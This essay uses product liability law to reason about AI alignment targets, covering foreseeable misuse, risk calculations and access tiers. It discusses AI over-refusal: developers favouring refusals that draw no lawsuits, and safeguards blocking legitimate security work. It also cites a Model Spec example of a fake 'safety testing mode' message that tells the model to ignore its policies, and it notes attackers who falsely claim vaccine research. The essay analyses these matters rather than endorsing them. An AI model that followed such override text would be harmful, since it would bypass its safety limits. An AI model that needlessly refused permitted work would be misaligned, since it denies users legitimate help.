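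American law on chatbots is less settled. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, considers it unclear whether courts will extend strict product liability to language models. But Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) report in *USA Trends and Developments* that a federal court in Florida let a design-defect claim against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025.

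### Knowledge, cost and profit

A product's maker usually knows more about its dangers than the people who use it. The Supreme Court of California made manufacturers justify their designs for this reason, noting that the feasibility and cost of alternatives are matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". The European Union gives a similar reason for easing the burden of proof on injured people in technically complex cases.

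The gap between what makers and the public know about a product's risks is wider for AI than for cars. Most drivers know that cars crash and roughly what happens when they do. A parent who reads a child's conversations with a chatbot sees one user, while the developer can look for patterns across millions of users and has its own test results. If one user in a thousand starts to treat a homework assistant as a confidant, the developer will probably know long before any school does.

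Makers can also often prevent a harm more easily than anyone else. In 1970 the Supreme Court of California considered an earthmoving machine whose driver could not see a person standing one to 48 feet behind it. The judges thought a jury could fault the manufacturer for not fitting two rear-view mirrors or something equivalent. Without mirrors, every building site would need a lookout. Similarly, a developer can train its model once to ask about a child's age and weight before it discusses a dose, which is easier than teaching every parent to mention them.

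However, a harm may be cheapest to prevent outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about phishing. Under the argument from cost, a developer that has considered phishing can leave most of the defence to email providers, but it cannot ignore phishing merely because fraud is not an intended use.

A third argument is that it is unfair for a company to earn money from an activity and leave its predictable harms to strangers. In 1969, California's judges extended liability to injured bystanders because their injuries were "a perfectly foreseeable risk of the maker's enterprise", a passage quoted in *Shepard v. Superior Court*. A chatbot company earns the same subscription from a lonely person who talks to the model all night as from an accountant who uses it for spreadsheets. It earns very little from thieves specifically, but it does profit from offering the model to everyone with few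 checks, which also benefits thieves.

The argument from profit is the least useful of the three for writing an alignment target. It concerns who should pay for a harm, and a company could pay every victim in full without changing how its model behaves. The arguments from knowledge and cost concern who can prevent the harm, which is much closer to what a developer has to decide.

### One injury and millions of conversations

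A rule that works for courts might mislead developers, because a court looks at one injury after it has happened, while a developer writes an alignment target in advance for millions of conversations.

The basic calculation is the same for both. The Eighth Circuit quoted a summary of negligence law that weighs the likelihood and gravity of a harm against the burden of the precautions that would avoid it. For a change in a model's behaviour, the developer has to add up the effects on every class of conversation. Let N_k be the number of conversations in class *k*, q_k the amount by which the change lowers the chance of harm in each one, and L_k the severity of that harm. The change is worth making when

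Σ N_k × q_k × L_k > B,

where B is the total cost of the change, including any help that users lose. In a class where the change makes harm more likely, q_k is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could make its model ask about a user's safety whenever it detects a possible sign of distress. Over ten million conversations, this would prevent six serious injuries and interrupt 100,000 people who were in no danger. The change is worthwhile if preventing one injury matters more than avoiding about 16,700 interruptions. That is almost certainly true if each interruption is one extra sentence. It is less clear if the model stops until the user replies, and some of the 100,000 people give up on something important.

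A jury would hear from one of the injured people but would know the 100,000 only as a number in an expert's report. This could lead the jury to prefer the more cautious behaviour even where the calculation supports the less cautious one.

Product law partly answers this, because a design is a decision made in advance for many people. Every buyer of a 1963 Corvair got the same steering shaft, so the judges could not impose a duty for Larsen's car alone. Courts also consider how a safer alternative would affect other people. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California discussed an earlier case about a car whose fuel tank had exploded. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but created a greater risk in more common accidents, and the jury had to be able to consider this. Guide 51 similarly warns designers against reducing one risk in a way that creates another, intolerable one.

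Even if juries weigh all this perfectly, a verdict establishes only that one design was defective, and the maker still has to work out what to build instead. The person writing an alignment target has to make that choice, so product law can help show which conversations the target should cover, but it doesn't settle what the model should do in them.

### Hindsight

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and it is a danger in any legal test based on what a company could have foreseen. After a death, for example, a few ambiguous sentences in a long conversation can look like a clear warning.

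Under California's risk-benefit test, a maker that took reasonable precautions can still be liable if the jury concludes "upon hindsight" that its design was unsafe. That may be a sensible way to decide who pays, but a developer cannot use it to specify how a model should behave, because the developer does not yet know which conversations will end badly. A developer that tried to guess what a future jury would condemn might train its model to avoid anything that could look bad in court, including conversations that help most of the people who have them.

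Other rules depend more on what the maker could have known. The Restatement refers to foreseeable risks. Under the European Union directive, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may withdraw this defence in some circumstances. The relevant period continues after release for as long as the maker controls the product, for example because it can supply updates. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could not rely only on what people knew when the model launched.

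The European Union also treats unexpected use of a product differently from unexpected behaviour by the product. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A developer might therefore have a good excuse if nobody could have predicted the use, but a much weaker one if the use was ordinary and only the model's reply was unexpected.

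Hindsight bias can distort judgments of past decisions, but a developer can predict future use without it. The judges in Larsen's case relied on national figures, including 49,000 deaths in motor vehicle accidents in 1965, rather than on his crash to show that crashes were predictable. A developer can make the same kind of estimate from its records of use. Before a release, it can also write down which uses it expects and how common it thinks they will be. If someone is later hurt, critics can compare the harm with what the developer expected.

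### What "reasonably" means

Neither "reasonably foreseeable" nor "readily predictable" has a numerical threshold. Agarwal, who writes about risk management for medical devices, observes that manufacturers find both terms hard to apply, and that what is reasonable in one market may not be in another. The AI Act's risk management duty has the same weakness, because the Act sets no numerical threshold for how much bias or intrusion on privacy is acceptable (Teichmann, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*).

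Teichmann suggests reading the Act through a principle from safety engineering, under which a company should make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The principle gives a developer a procedure, but the developer still has to decide what counts as grossly more. Engineers who train a model have to turn such judgements into examples and scores, and two teams that both meant to be reasonable could produce quite different models.

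The vagueness of "foreseeable" is less of a problem for an alignment target than for a lawsuit. A court has to decide whether a use was foreseeable, because one side must win. A developer can instead estimate how often each use will occur and how bad a poor reply would be. It might estimate that one conversation in 500 will involve a question about medicine doses and one in five million a question about poisoning a reservoir. The second use is rare enough for lawyers to argue about whether anyone should have foreseen it, but the harm is so severe that the developer should plan for it anyway.

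Limiting the target to intended use would not avoid the problem either, because someone would still have to decide what the company's advertising implies and how well the model must perform.

### How much a developer can foresee

Cars have fairly few kinds of accident, and safety engineers can study most of them with crash tests. But people ask a general-purpose model about almost anything. If the alignment target has to cover every foreseeable use, it may exclude almost no uses, and "foreseeable" would then not help the developer decide what to work on.

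The pontoon argument in Evans's case supports the same point. People foreseeably drive into rivers, so if foreseeability alone created a duty, every car would have to float. The Eighth Circuit also rejected that conclusion, although it held that makers must design for collisions. A maker has to consider every foreseeable risk, but what it must do about each one depends on how likely and serious the harm is and what a remedy would cost. Collisions were common and often deadly, and a safer steering shaft was feasible, whereas floating cars would be expensive and help very few people.

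A developer can sort foreseeable uses of a model in the same way, so covering them does not require a separate rule for each one. A general instruction to be helpful and honest will cover most uses, such as a request for a wedding speech or a packing list. Questions about doses, suicide and weapons need more specific guidance.

The comparison with cars is imperfect because AI developers have less evidence about how people will use their products. By 1968 the judges could rely on decades of accident statistics. When a model gains a new ability, nobody has figures on how people will use it, so the developer has to guess from similar products and its own tests.

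### Crimes by users

Product law is weakest as a guide to deliberate misuse. The Eighth Circuit kept what it called the customary limits for "unintended and unforeseeable use", and several courts have been reluctant to require manufacturers to plan for lawbreaking. In a Texas case that the Eighth Circuit described, General Motors had designed an ignition switch that let drivers remove the key while the engine was running. Texas law prohibited leaving a car unattended with its engine on, and the state court refused to presume that General Motors should have expected drivers to break that law. Many people would find that surprising today, since leaving an engine running is a fairly common offence.

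In the Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, a man injured by a speeding driver sued the maker of the driver's car. The majority rejected the claim because of the ruling against the Evans family. A dissenting judge would have let it continue because General Motors had allegedly built a car that could far exceed any legal speed limit and emphasised speed in its advertising. On this view, a company that promotes a dangerous capability can less easily claim that it did not foresee customers using it.

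Technical standards also differ on whether foreseeable misuse can be deliberate. Serbia's standards body, ISS, publishes a definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse with a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". Medical device standards, though, give sabotage and the intentional disregard of safety information as examples of "abnormal use", which the Johner Institute, a consultancy, distinguishes from foreseeable misuse.

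Makers can still be liable for some of the harm that criminals cause. Under the European Union directive, a company whose defective product causes harm cannot reduce its liability because a third party contributed. According to the recitals, weak cybersecurity can itself be a defect. If a criminal hijacks someone's AI assistant and uses it to empty their bank account, the owner is the victim of an attack that the maker should have guarded against. A claim against the maker has much less legal support when the assistant's owner is the criminal.

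A developer has good reason not to copy this limit into its alignment target. Courts hesitate to make a company pay for someone else's crime partly because the criminal is more to blame. A developer deciding how its model should reply to a request for help with a burglary has to consider whether the reply would make the burglary easier, not how to divide the blame, because the householder's loss is the same whoever is at fault. A model may also have information that a car never has, because some users state their plans to it.

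That advantage disappears when users conceal their plans. The developer then has to weigh the harm done by a few users against the benefit to everyone else, and precedents about cars are little help in doing this.

### Uses that cause no injury

Product law is also of very little help with legitimate uses that the developer did not plan for. If a chatbot refuses to tell a shopkeeper about shoplifting methods, the shopkeeper may lose some stock but has no injury of the kind that leads to a design-defect claim. Courts consider a product's usefulness mainly as a reason to excuse its risks. Under California's test, a manufacturer can defend a dangerous design by showing that the safer alternative would have made the product worse for its users. A plaintiff cannot win under that test by showing only that a perfectly safe product should have been more helpful.

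A developer that based its alignment target only on product law would therefore limit the harm its model does across all foreseeable uses, but would have no reason to make the model good at harmless uses it had not planned. It might even prefer the model to refuse those uses, because a refusal seldom leads to a lawsuit. The argument for helping the shopkeeper, or the grieving person who wants to talk late at night, has to start from the good it would do them.

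## The mixed position: help defined by intended use, limits by foreseeable misuse

A developer can base what a model should do well on its intended uses, and what it must not do on foreseeable misuse. A homework assistant specified this way would explain algebra patiently, because it is meant to help pupils with schoolwork. It would also refuse to help anyone poison a reservoir, even though its developer never intended it to discuss reservoirs.

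Under the mixed position, the developer maximises expected value over intended conversations while keeping the risk in every foreseeable class of use below a ceiling. This gives the developer a reason to make the model good at its intended tasks, whereas product liability law does not.

### Hard rules and defaults

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, not even OpenAI when it sends the model a message for a particular product. Only OpenAI can vary a "system" rule, for example according to the user's age. The next two levels are the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of users. The lowest level is "guidelines", which the model can set aside when the context suggests that the user would want it to.

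Until September 2025, OpenAI gave its fixed rules and its own system messages the same authority. It then separated the two to make clear which rules hold in every conversation. In one of the Spec's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" and instructs the model to ignore all safety policies. When a user asks for a sexual story about a high-school student and a teacher, the model should still refuse.

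Some defaults are easier to change than others. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are harder to turn off because the user must ask explicitly, which OpenAI says keeps the change visible. Users can generally have the model mock them despite a default against abuse, but no request lifts the rule against helping to build a bomb.

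The hard rules are often narrower than a ban on a whole subject. The model may describe methamphetamine, name its chemical components and explain its dangers, but it must not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even to someone who says the question is historical. In most cases it may also translate or summarise dangerous text that a user already has, since OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk. It must not fill in a missing step or correct a mistake in the instructions.

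The blogger thezvi described the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec as essentially three specifications: a chain of command, safety rules and performance rules. That is close to the mixed position, except that OpenAI does not define help by listing intended uses. The model should refuse only when the chain of command requires it, so by default it should help with anything OpenAI has not restricted. A narrower intended use usually comes later from a business, which might tell the model that it is working for a recipe app.

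This default fills a gap in the mixed position. A developer that defined good help only by intended uses would have no reason to care whether the model gave good answers to unplanned but legitimate questions, such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting.

Google combines help and limits in a similar way for its Gemini chatbot. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* set the goal of being "maximally helpful" while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm or offence, such as instructions for suicide. Unlike OpenAI, which lets users ask for insults, Google includes offence among the things to avoid. Google also writes that it "aspires" to have Gemini avoid the listed outputs, while OpenAI phrases its root rules as commands. When Google released the guidelines in July 2024, it also set out what it expected of Gemini's users, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code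 for Gemini chatbot* (2024). OpenAI keeps its expectations of users in a separate usage policy.

### Why write the limits down

In March 2026 OpenAI gave several reasons for writing longer rules than an instruction to be helpful and safe, even for a capable model. One is that a model rarely knows the user's intent, what will happen to its answer or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. A question about a drug dose might come from a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription, or from a parent giving medicine at home. A more intelligent model would reason better about these possibilities but still would not know which was true.

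OpenAI also argues that intelligence does not settle disagreements about values. People differ on how much freedom to give up for how much safety, and they can argue about a developer's choice only if the developer has written it down. Specific rules also make the model more predictable, because similar requests get similar replies.

The company concedes that some of its rules only made up for the weakness of earlier models. For example, it once told models to show their working before they answered a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training. That rule was about the quality of help, and a developer may need fewer such rules as models improve. It will still need limits on misuse to make up for facts that the model lacks.

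A developer that cannot tell whether anyone will check a dose still has to decide how strict those limits should be. It could assume that somebody will check or that nobody will. Either assumption could be wrong, so the developer needs some way to compare the two mistakes.

### Intended purpose and misuse in Article 9

The European Union's AI Act takes a version of the mixed position for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education. *Article 9*, reproduced on a European Commission page as amended up to July 2026, requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. The provider must then estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise both from that use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse".

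Performance tests are narrower. They have to show that the system works consistently for its intended purpose, using measures and thresholds that the provider chose beforehand to suit that purpose. For example, a provider of software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs has to test how well the software ranks them. If managers will predictably use the same scores to decide whom to dismiss, the provider also has to evaluate that risk, but it does not have to make the software good at choosing people to dismiss.

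The article is less clear about what the provider must do after evaluating the misuse. Paragraph 2(d) calls for measures against the risks identified under 2(a), which mentions only the intended purpose. Read alone, it would let the provider study the dismissals and then do nothing. But paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", as far as technically feasible, and paragraph 2 includes misuse. Reading the duty to cover misuse makes more sense, since requiring an evaluation that led to nothing would have little point. Teichmann also reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art.

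Paragraph 3 limits the whole duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider of the ranking software could leave current employees out of the rankings and warn customers not to use the scores for dismissals, but it could do very little about a manager who copied old scores into a notebook.

Article 9 requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, to be "judged to be acceptable". Unlike OpenAI's root rules, it does not name anything that a system must never do. The provider has to work out what is acceptable, and a simple calculation can help.

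### When an answer does more good than harm

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that many people send a model the same message, and a share *p* of them mean harm. An answer is worth *b* to each of the others. For each person who means harm, it adds *u* to the chance that they will cause a harm of size *h*. (The earlier inequality about phishing emails treated the extra harm as a single quantity, which is now *u* × *h*.) Answering is better than refusing when

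(1 − p) × b > p × u × h.

Suppose one sender in 1,000 intends harm, so p = 0.001, and let b = 1 and u = 0.05. The average benefit per message is 0.999 and the average harm is 0.00005 × h, so answering is better when h is below 19,980. If the answer is worth a dollar to an ordinary user, the developer should accept the risk of a $10,000 theft but not of a $1 million fraud.

The result depends heavily on who is asking. If one sender in 100 means harm, the largest acceptable harm falls to 1,980. If only one in 10,000 does, it rises to about 200,000. The same calculation can start from the harm and give the share of harmful senders that the developer can tolerate:

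| Size of the harm (h) | Answering is better if harmful senders are fewer than |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 51 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 50 million |

When the harm is small, a developer can be badly wrong about its users and still make the right choice. Suppose it thinks one sender in 1,000 is a thief when the true figure is one in 100. If the harm is 1,000, it should answer either way. If the harm is a billion, it would need to know that fewer than one sender in 50 million is dangerous before answering. Records of past use could not establish that if only 10,000 people a year ask the question.

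People who mean harm can word their requests to fit a model's rules. Suppose that a model refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, but makes an exception for anyone who claims to be developing a vaccine. Attackers have a strong reason to make that claim, so they could easily be a larger share of the people who make it than of everyone who asks. For a harm of a million, the exception is justified only if fewer than one in 50,000 of the people who make the claim are dangerous, and the model cannot check.

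For severe harms, a firm rule is safer than judgement in each conversation. The rule will sometimes turn away a real vaccine researcher, which is a loss, but a clever story will not get around it unless the model fails to follow it. Shoplifting does only modest harm, so a developer can let the model use its judgement and accept that it will occasionally help a thief.

A model can also give part of an answer. If the harm is 100,000 and the other numbers are as before, a full answer has an expected value of about −4.0 per message and a refusal has a value of zero. Suppose a general overview is worth 0.8 to an honest user and adds only 0.001 to the chance of harm. Its expected value is about 0.7, which is higher than that of either a full answer or a refusal. OpenAI's rule about methamphetamine follows the same logic, because an overview of the drug is useful to a worried parent but of little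 use to someone setting up a laboratory.

### Access tiers

A developer can reduce the share of harmful senders by finding out who its users are. The model cannot do this well, because under the 2025 Model Spec it should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, and anyone with bad intent could lie. The company can instead check people's identity and work outside the conversation, then apply different limits to those it approves. If vetting cuts the share of harmful senders from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the largest acceptable harm in the illustration rises from about 20,000 to about two million.

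Developers have taken this furthest in cybersecurity, where the skill that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also lets a criminal exploit it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this as its reason for blocking most cybersecurity work on the models that it offers to the general public. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced looser blocking for professionals who pass its checks, in three tiers. The details come from Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026):

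- **Defense** covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software.
- **Red Team** adds authorised penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission.
- **Specialized** has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

Helping such people can have large benefits. Claims Journal reported that organisations with early access to Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. They would have found some of these without the models, so a uniform refusal would not have prevented all of the discoveries.

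OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers above ordinary access, Blue and Red. The limits depend on the model as well as the user. According to OpenAI, a security professional with Blue access meets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red access. This makes sense if a more capable model adds more to an attacker's chance of success. Approved users also have to turn Daybreak on before the limits change, and some safeguards remain even with Red access. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) had stated the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

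Biology raises the same problem. In May 2026, OpenAI extended access to a model called GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and American government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). SecureBio, which tests how AI models handle dangerous biology, describes 542 prompts by specialists, sorted into three tiers, in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). SecureBio thinks developers should restrict the most dangerous topics, let verified researchers discuss risky ones, and keep ordinary biology open to everyone.

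Tiers can also tighten the limits. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. The model should refuse to take part in immersive violent or sexual role play with them or to help them conceal harm, and it should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there is a credible risk. The limits are stricter because the same reply may be more dangerous to a 14-year-old than to an adult, even though most teenagers mean no harm to anyone.

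An access tier does not always change the alignment target. Anthropic describes its change as reducing "blocking classifiers", programs that detect and stop certain requests, so the underlying model may have the same target for everyone. OpenAI also gives some Red customers separate models built for cybersecurity, such as GPT-6 Cyber, and can train those to a different target.

### Limits that require help

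The mixed position assumes that a developer can distinguish help from limits, but refusing can be as dangerous as answering. If someone smells gas in the kitchen and the model declines to advise them, they might stay in the house. Some of OpenAI's root rules require the model to help. It should try to prevent imminent physical harm and tell a person at risk of suicide that help exists.

A wrong medicine dose is also hard to classify. OpenAI treats it as an "execution error", distinct from the harm a model does by obeying a bad instruction. On that view, a wrong dose is a failure to help properly. But it could also kill a child, so a developer might reasonably want a firm limit on how often the model gets doses wrong.

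The developer can solve much of this problem by sorting its instructions by who may change them, rather than by whether they help or restrict. A company that runs a recipe app may tell the model not to discuss sport, but it may not tell the model to ignore a gas leak. In the formal version, the risk in each class can include harm from silence as well as harm from an answer, so staying under the ceiling sometimes requires the model to speak. For medicine, the developer could set a ceiling on dangerous errors and treat other features of the answer, such as clarity, as ordinary quality.

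The mixed position works less well for computer security. Developers advertise their models for work such as finding flaws in one's own code, but the reply may also be what an attacker needs. Anthropic acknowledges that its public safeguards block some legitimate secure coding and says it is working to reduce these mistakes. Better detection can help tell some of these requests apart, but as long as a programmer and an attacker can send the same code with the same question, the developer has to decide how much legitimate help it is willing to block to prevent misuse.

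The boundary between an overview and a set of instructions also depends partly on judgement. OpenAI wants its rules to be specific enough for two readers to agree on whether a reply clearly follows or clearly breaks them, but accepts that borderline cases may require judgement. Mistakes in those cases are tolerable for an ordinary default, but when the potential harm is severe, the developer can set the limit well short of the dangerous detail, so that a model that slightly oversteps it still doesn't provide that detail.

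### People whom vetting leaves out

Vetting turns away many people who mean no harm. To get Daybreak Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, and OpenAI still does not guarantee approval. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team tier. Independent researchers who apply for Anthropic's Defense tier need a record of reporting vulnerabilities. A student who wants to learn security work has no such record yet, and may find it harder to build one without the better tools.

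Tiers can even make the public limits stricter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask a security question. An answer is worth 10 to each of 10,000 professionals and 1 to each of 89,900 other honest users. The remaining 100 people are criminals, and an answer adds 0.05 to each one's chance of causing a harm of 30,000. If the developer has to treat everyone alike, it should answer, because the total benefit of 189,900 exceeds the expected harm of 150,000.

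If the developer can identify all the professionals and answer them separately, it should refuse everyone else, because the benefit of answering them is only 89,900 and the expected harm is still 150,000. This raises the total value from 39,900 to 100,000 by avoiding the expected harm, but the professionals get no more help than before, and the 89,900 other honest users lose theirs. Anyone defending tiers has to take this loss seriously, and can't dismiss it by saying that the excluded users would have been refused anyway, because without the tier the developer might have answered them.

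Developers can reduce the loss by letting trusted organisations work for people who lack access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which security companies, including CrowdStrike and Cisco, use its restricted models to protect customers who cannot use the models themselves. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that after attacks on American water systems, the company offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. Measures like these reach organisations far more easily than they reach the student.

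Excluding people from a model is harder to defend when the test for access has little to do with how they plan to use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that a directive from President Trump in June had blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and that Anthropic took both offline to comply. That test would have excluded a hospital's security team in Toronto but not an American criminal. Later that month the government let Anthropic offer one of the models to a small group of security workers and infrastructure providers. OpenAI, which had to limit its own new model to customers the administration approved, said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In October, Anthropic was still vetting members of its least restricted tier together with the government.

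## Whether a general-purpose model has an intended use

The argument for specifying behaviour for intended use and the mixed position both depend on knowing which uses the developer intends. This is easy to know for a homework assistant but harder for a *general-purpose model*, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products, because its developer may offer it for almost anything.

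The developer of a general-purpose model could say that it intends every lawful use, so that the alignment target covers almost everything except misuse. It could also say that it has no particular use in mind, which would leave no intended uses to test the model against. Either way, intended use gives engineers very little help in deciding what to work on.

European lawmakers have struggled with this problem since 2021, because many of the duties in the AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose.

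### Purpose in European product law

*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the idea of intended purpose to EU rules on product safety and consumer protection. For example, a manufacturer of geotextiles, which are permeable fabrics used to reinforce or drain the ground, has to meet one standard for fabric it intends for roads and another for fabric it intends for dams.

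Whether a product is good enough also depends partly on its purpose. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because the seller had sold it for competitions and it was too tall to enter them. Such a small error would not have undone most pony sales. If a pony were sold for any use a pony can serve, it could hardly be unfit for its purpose.

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose affects whether it counts as high-risk, and then how accurate it must be, how the provider tests it and how long the provider keeps its logs. Software that helps to decide immigration cases may need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs.

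According to Boine and Rolnick, general-purpose systems do not fit this scheme because they have no intended purpose. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the Act. OpenAI did not train its later model GPT-4 to play chess, but the model could play badly, probably because its training data included descriptions of games. Researchers also used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend.

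Boine and Rolnick also argue that the Act assumes "the purpose comes first, and the system comes second". The provider of a high-risk system must design it to reduce risks and must use data suited to the people it will assess. A provider that does not know whether its model will mark exams in Lisbon or assess asylum claims in Athens cannot choose the right data for either, and there are too many possible uses to prepare for them all.

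This argument is convincing for data and accuracy but less so for behaviour. A developer can decide in advance what its model should do when a user asks for a ranking, even if it cannot collect data on every group of people that somebody might rank.

### From no purpose to every purpose

In November 2021, the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate laws, proposed that a general-purpose system "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling one would therefore create no duties under the AI Act, and anyone who put it to a high-risk use would count as the provider instead.

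Six months later, the Council reversed its position. Under the new text, the provider of a general-purpose system that might be used in high-risk settings would have most of the duties for high-risk systems, unless it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or other accompanying information. Boine and Rolnick thought providers could simply have put the exclusion in their terms of use. In November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council left the details to later legislation.

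The final law regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). An assistant that a company builds on a general-purpose model is a system, so it can still be high-risk, depending again on its intended purpose.

The Council's 2021 text treated a general-purpose product as having no intended purpose. Under the Commission's current draft guidelines, such a product would have every high-risk purpose that its provider has not properly excluded. The Commission's view is closer to how people normally understand a seller's promises. A company that sells glue for all materials cannot easily claim that it did not intend the glue for use on wood.

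### Paragraphs 10 to 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 July. They explain which systems are high-risk. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of 2026. The Commission had apparently not done so by early December, so paragraph 12, the most disputed part, could still change. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027.

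The European Commission restates the Act's definitions in paragraph 10, then asks providers in paragraph 11 to describe their systems' functions and uses, "leaving no ambiguity".

Under paragraph 12, the Commission would consider the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation together. If these present the system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, "in particular" those that the system's abilities make "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".

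A provider could not exclude a use just by adding a sentence to its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. It has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. This requirement closes the gap that Boine and Rolnick saw in the May 2022 text.

Foreseeability therefore helps determine what a provider intends. Suppose teachers will predictably use a general assistant to mark exams. This is an intended use if the provider offers the assistant for everything and never mentions exams, but foreseeable misuse if the provider clearly and consistently excludes it.

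The provider of a narrow product lists the uses it intends, whereas under paragraph 12 the intended uses of a general-purpose product include every foreseeable high-risk use that the provider doesn't clearly exclude. The words "in particular" leave open whether they could also include a use that nobody foresaw, but it would be strange to say that a provider intended a use it had no reason to expect.

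Under the draft, a provider that successfully excludes every high-risk use does not have to evaluate what happens when people ignore the exclusion, because the Article 9 duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems. A developer that based its alignment target only on these duties would have less reason to plan for the uses it had identified as dangerous.

### Purpose or capability

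The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents large software companies, wants the Commission to revise these paragraphs. In July 2026, BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argued that the paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) developed the objection in September. Because a general-purpose system can by its nature do many things, BSA thinks the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a "capability test". It wants the Commission to delete the words about feasible and foreseeable uses.

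Paragraph 12 of the draft concerns the limits a provider sets in its materials and how clearly it describes them. It does not require the provider to prevent any use. A ladder company can state on every label and in every advertisement that nobody should use its ladders as scaffolding, but that doesn't make the use impossible. BSA nevertheless describes the draft as making a system high-risk unless the provider "consistently prevents every such use", which it says no provider can technically do.

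In addition to capability, the draft requires that the provider presented the system as broadly applicable and failed to limit it consistently. In a footnote elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission writes that software for evaluating contract bids is not high-risk "just because" it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, provided that it does not in practice select or reject the person instead of the proposal.

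BSA's objection is more convincing when a provider has not written any limits on use. Providers will probably present a general assistant as broadly applicable, so without written limits, its high-risk purposes depend largely on what it can do and what people will foreseeably do with it. If an update made an assistant good at assessing recorded job interviews, its intended purpose could expand even though nobody at the company had planned for that use. The company could prevent this by excluding interviews, but it would first have to notice the new ability.

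DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes paragraph 12 as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. "Presumption" is a more accurate term than "capability test" because a provider can overcome a presumption, though the law firm warns that this may be difficult.

In July BSA also asked for examples of limits that would be sufficient, which is reasonable because paragraph 12 contains none. But BSA's own proposal is too generous. It would let a provider avoid the high-risk category by clearly presenting its system as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Almost every seller of a general assistant could truthfully say that, including one that expected thousands of customers to use it for hiring.

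### Who changed the purpose

BSA's other main objection concerns Article 25 of the AI Act, which can transfer a provider's duties to someone else. If a customer changes the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", and the change makes it high-risk, the customer becomes the provider. BSA argues that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer is such a change, and that the customer should then be solely responsible because the original provider may not control the use or even know about it.

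The Commission summarises Article 25 in paragraph 14, so the disagreement is about what the system's purpose was before the customer did anything. If a provider promotes its assistant for hiring and a customer uses it for hiring, the customer has not changed the purpose. BSA claims that every high-risk use is a change of purpose, but that is true only if the system never had a high-risk purpose, which is the point in dispute.

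However, under paragraph 12, Article 25's rule about changing a system's purpose would apply to fewer systems. The rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and paragraph 12 would make more systems high-risk from the start.

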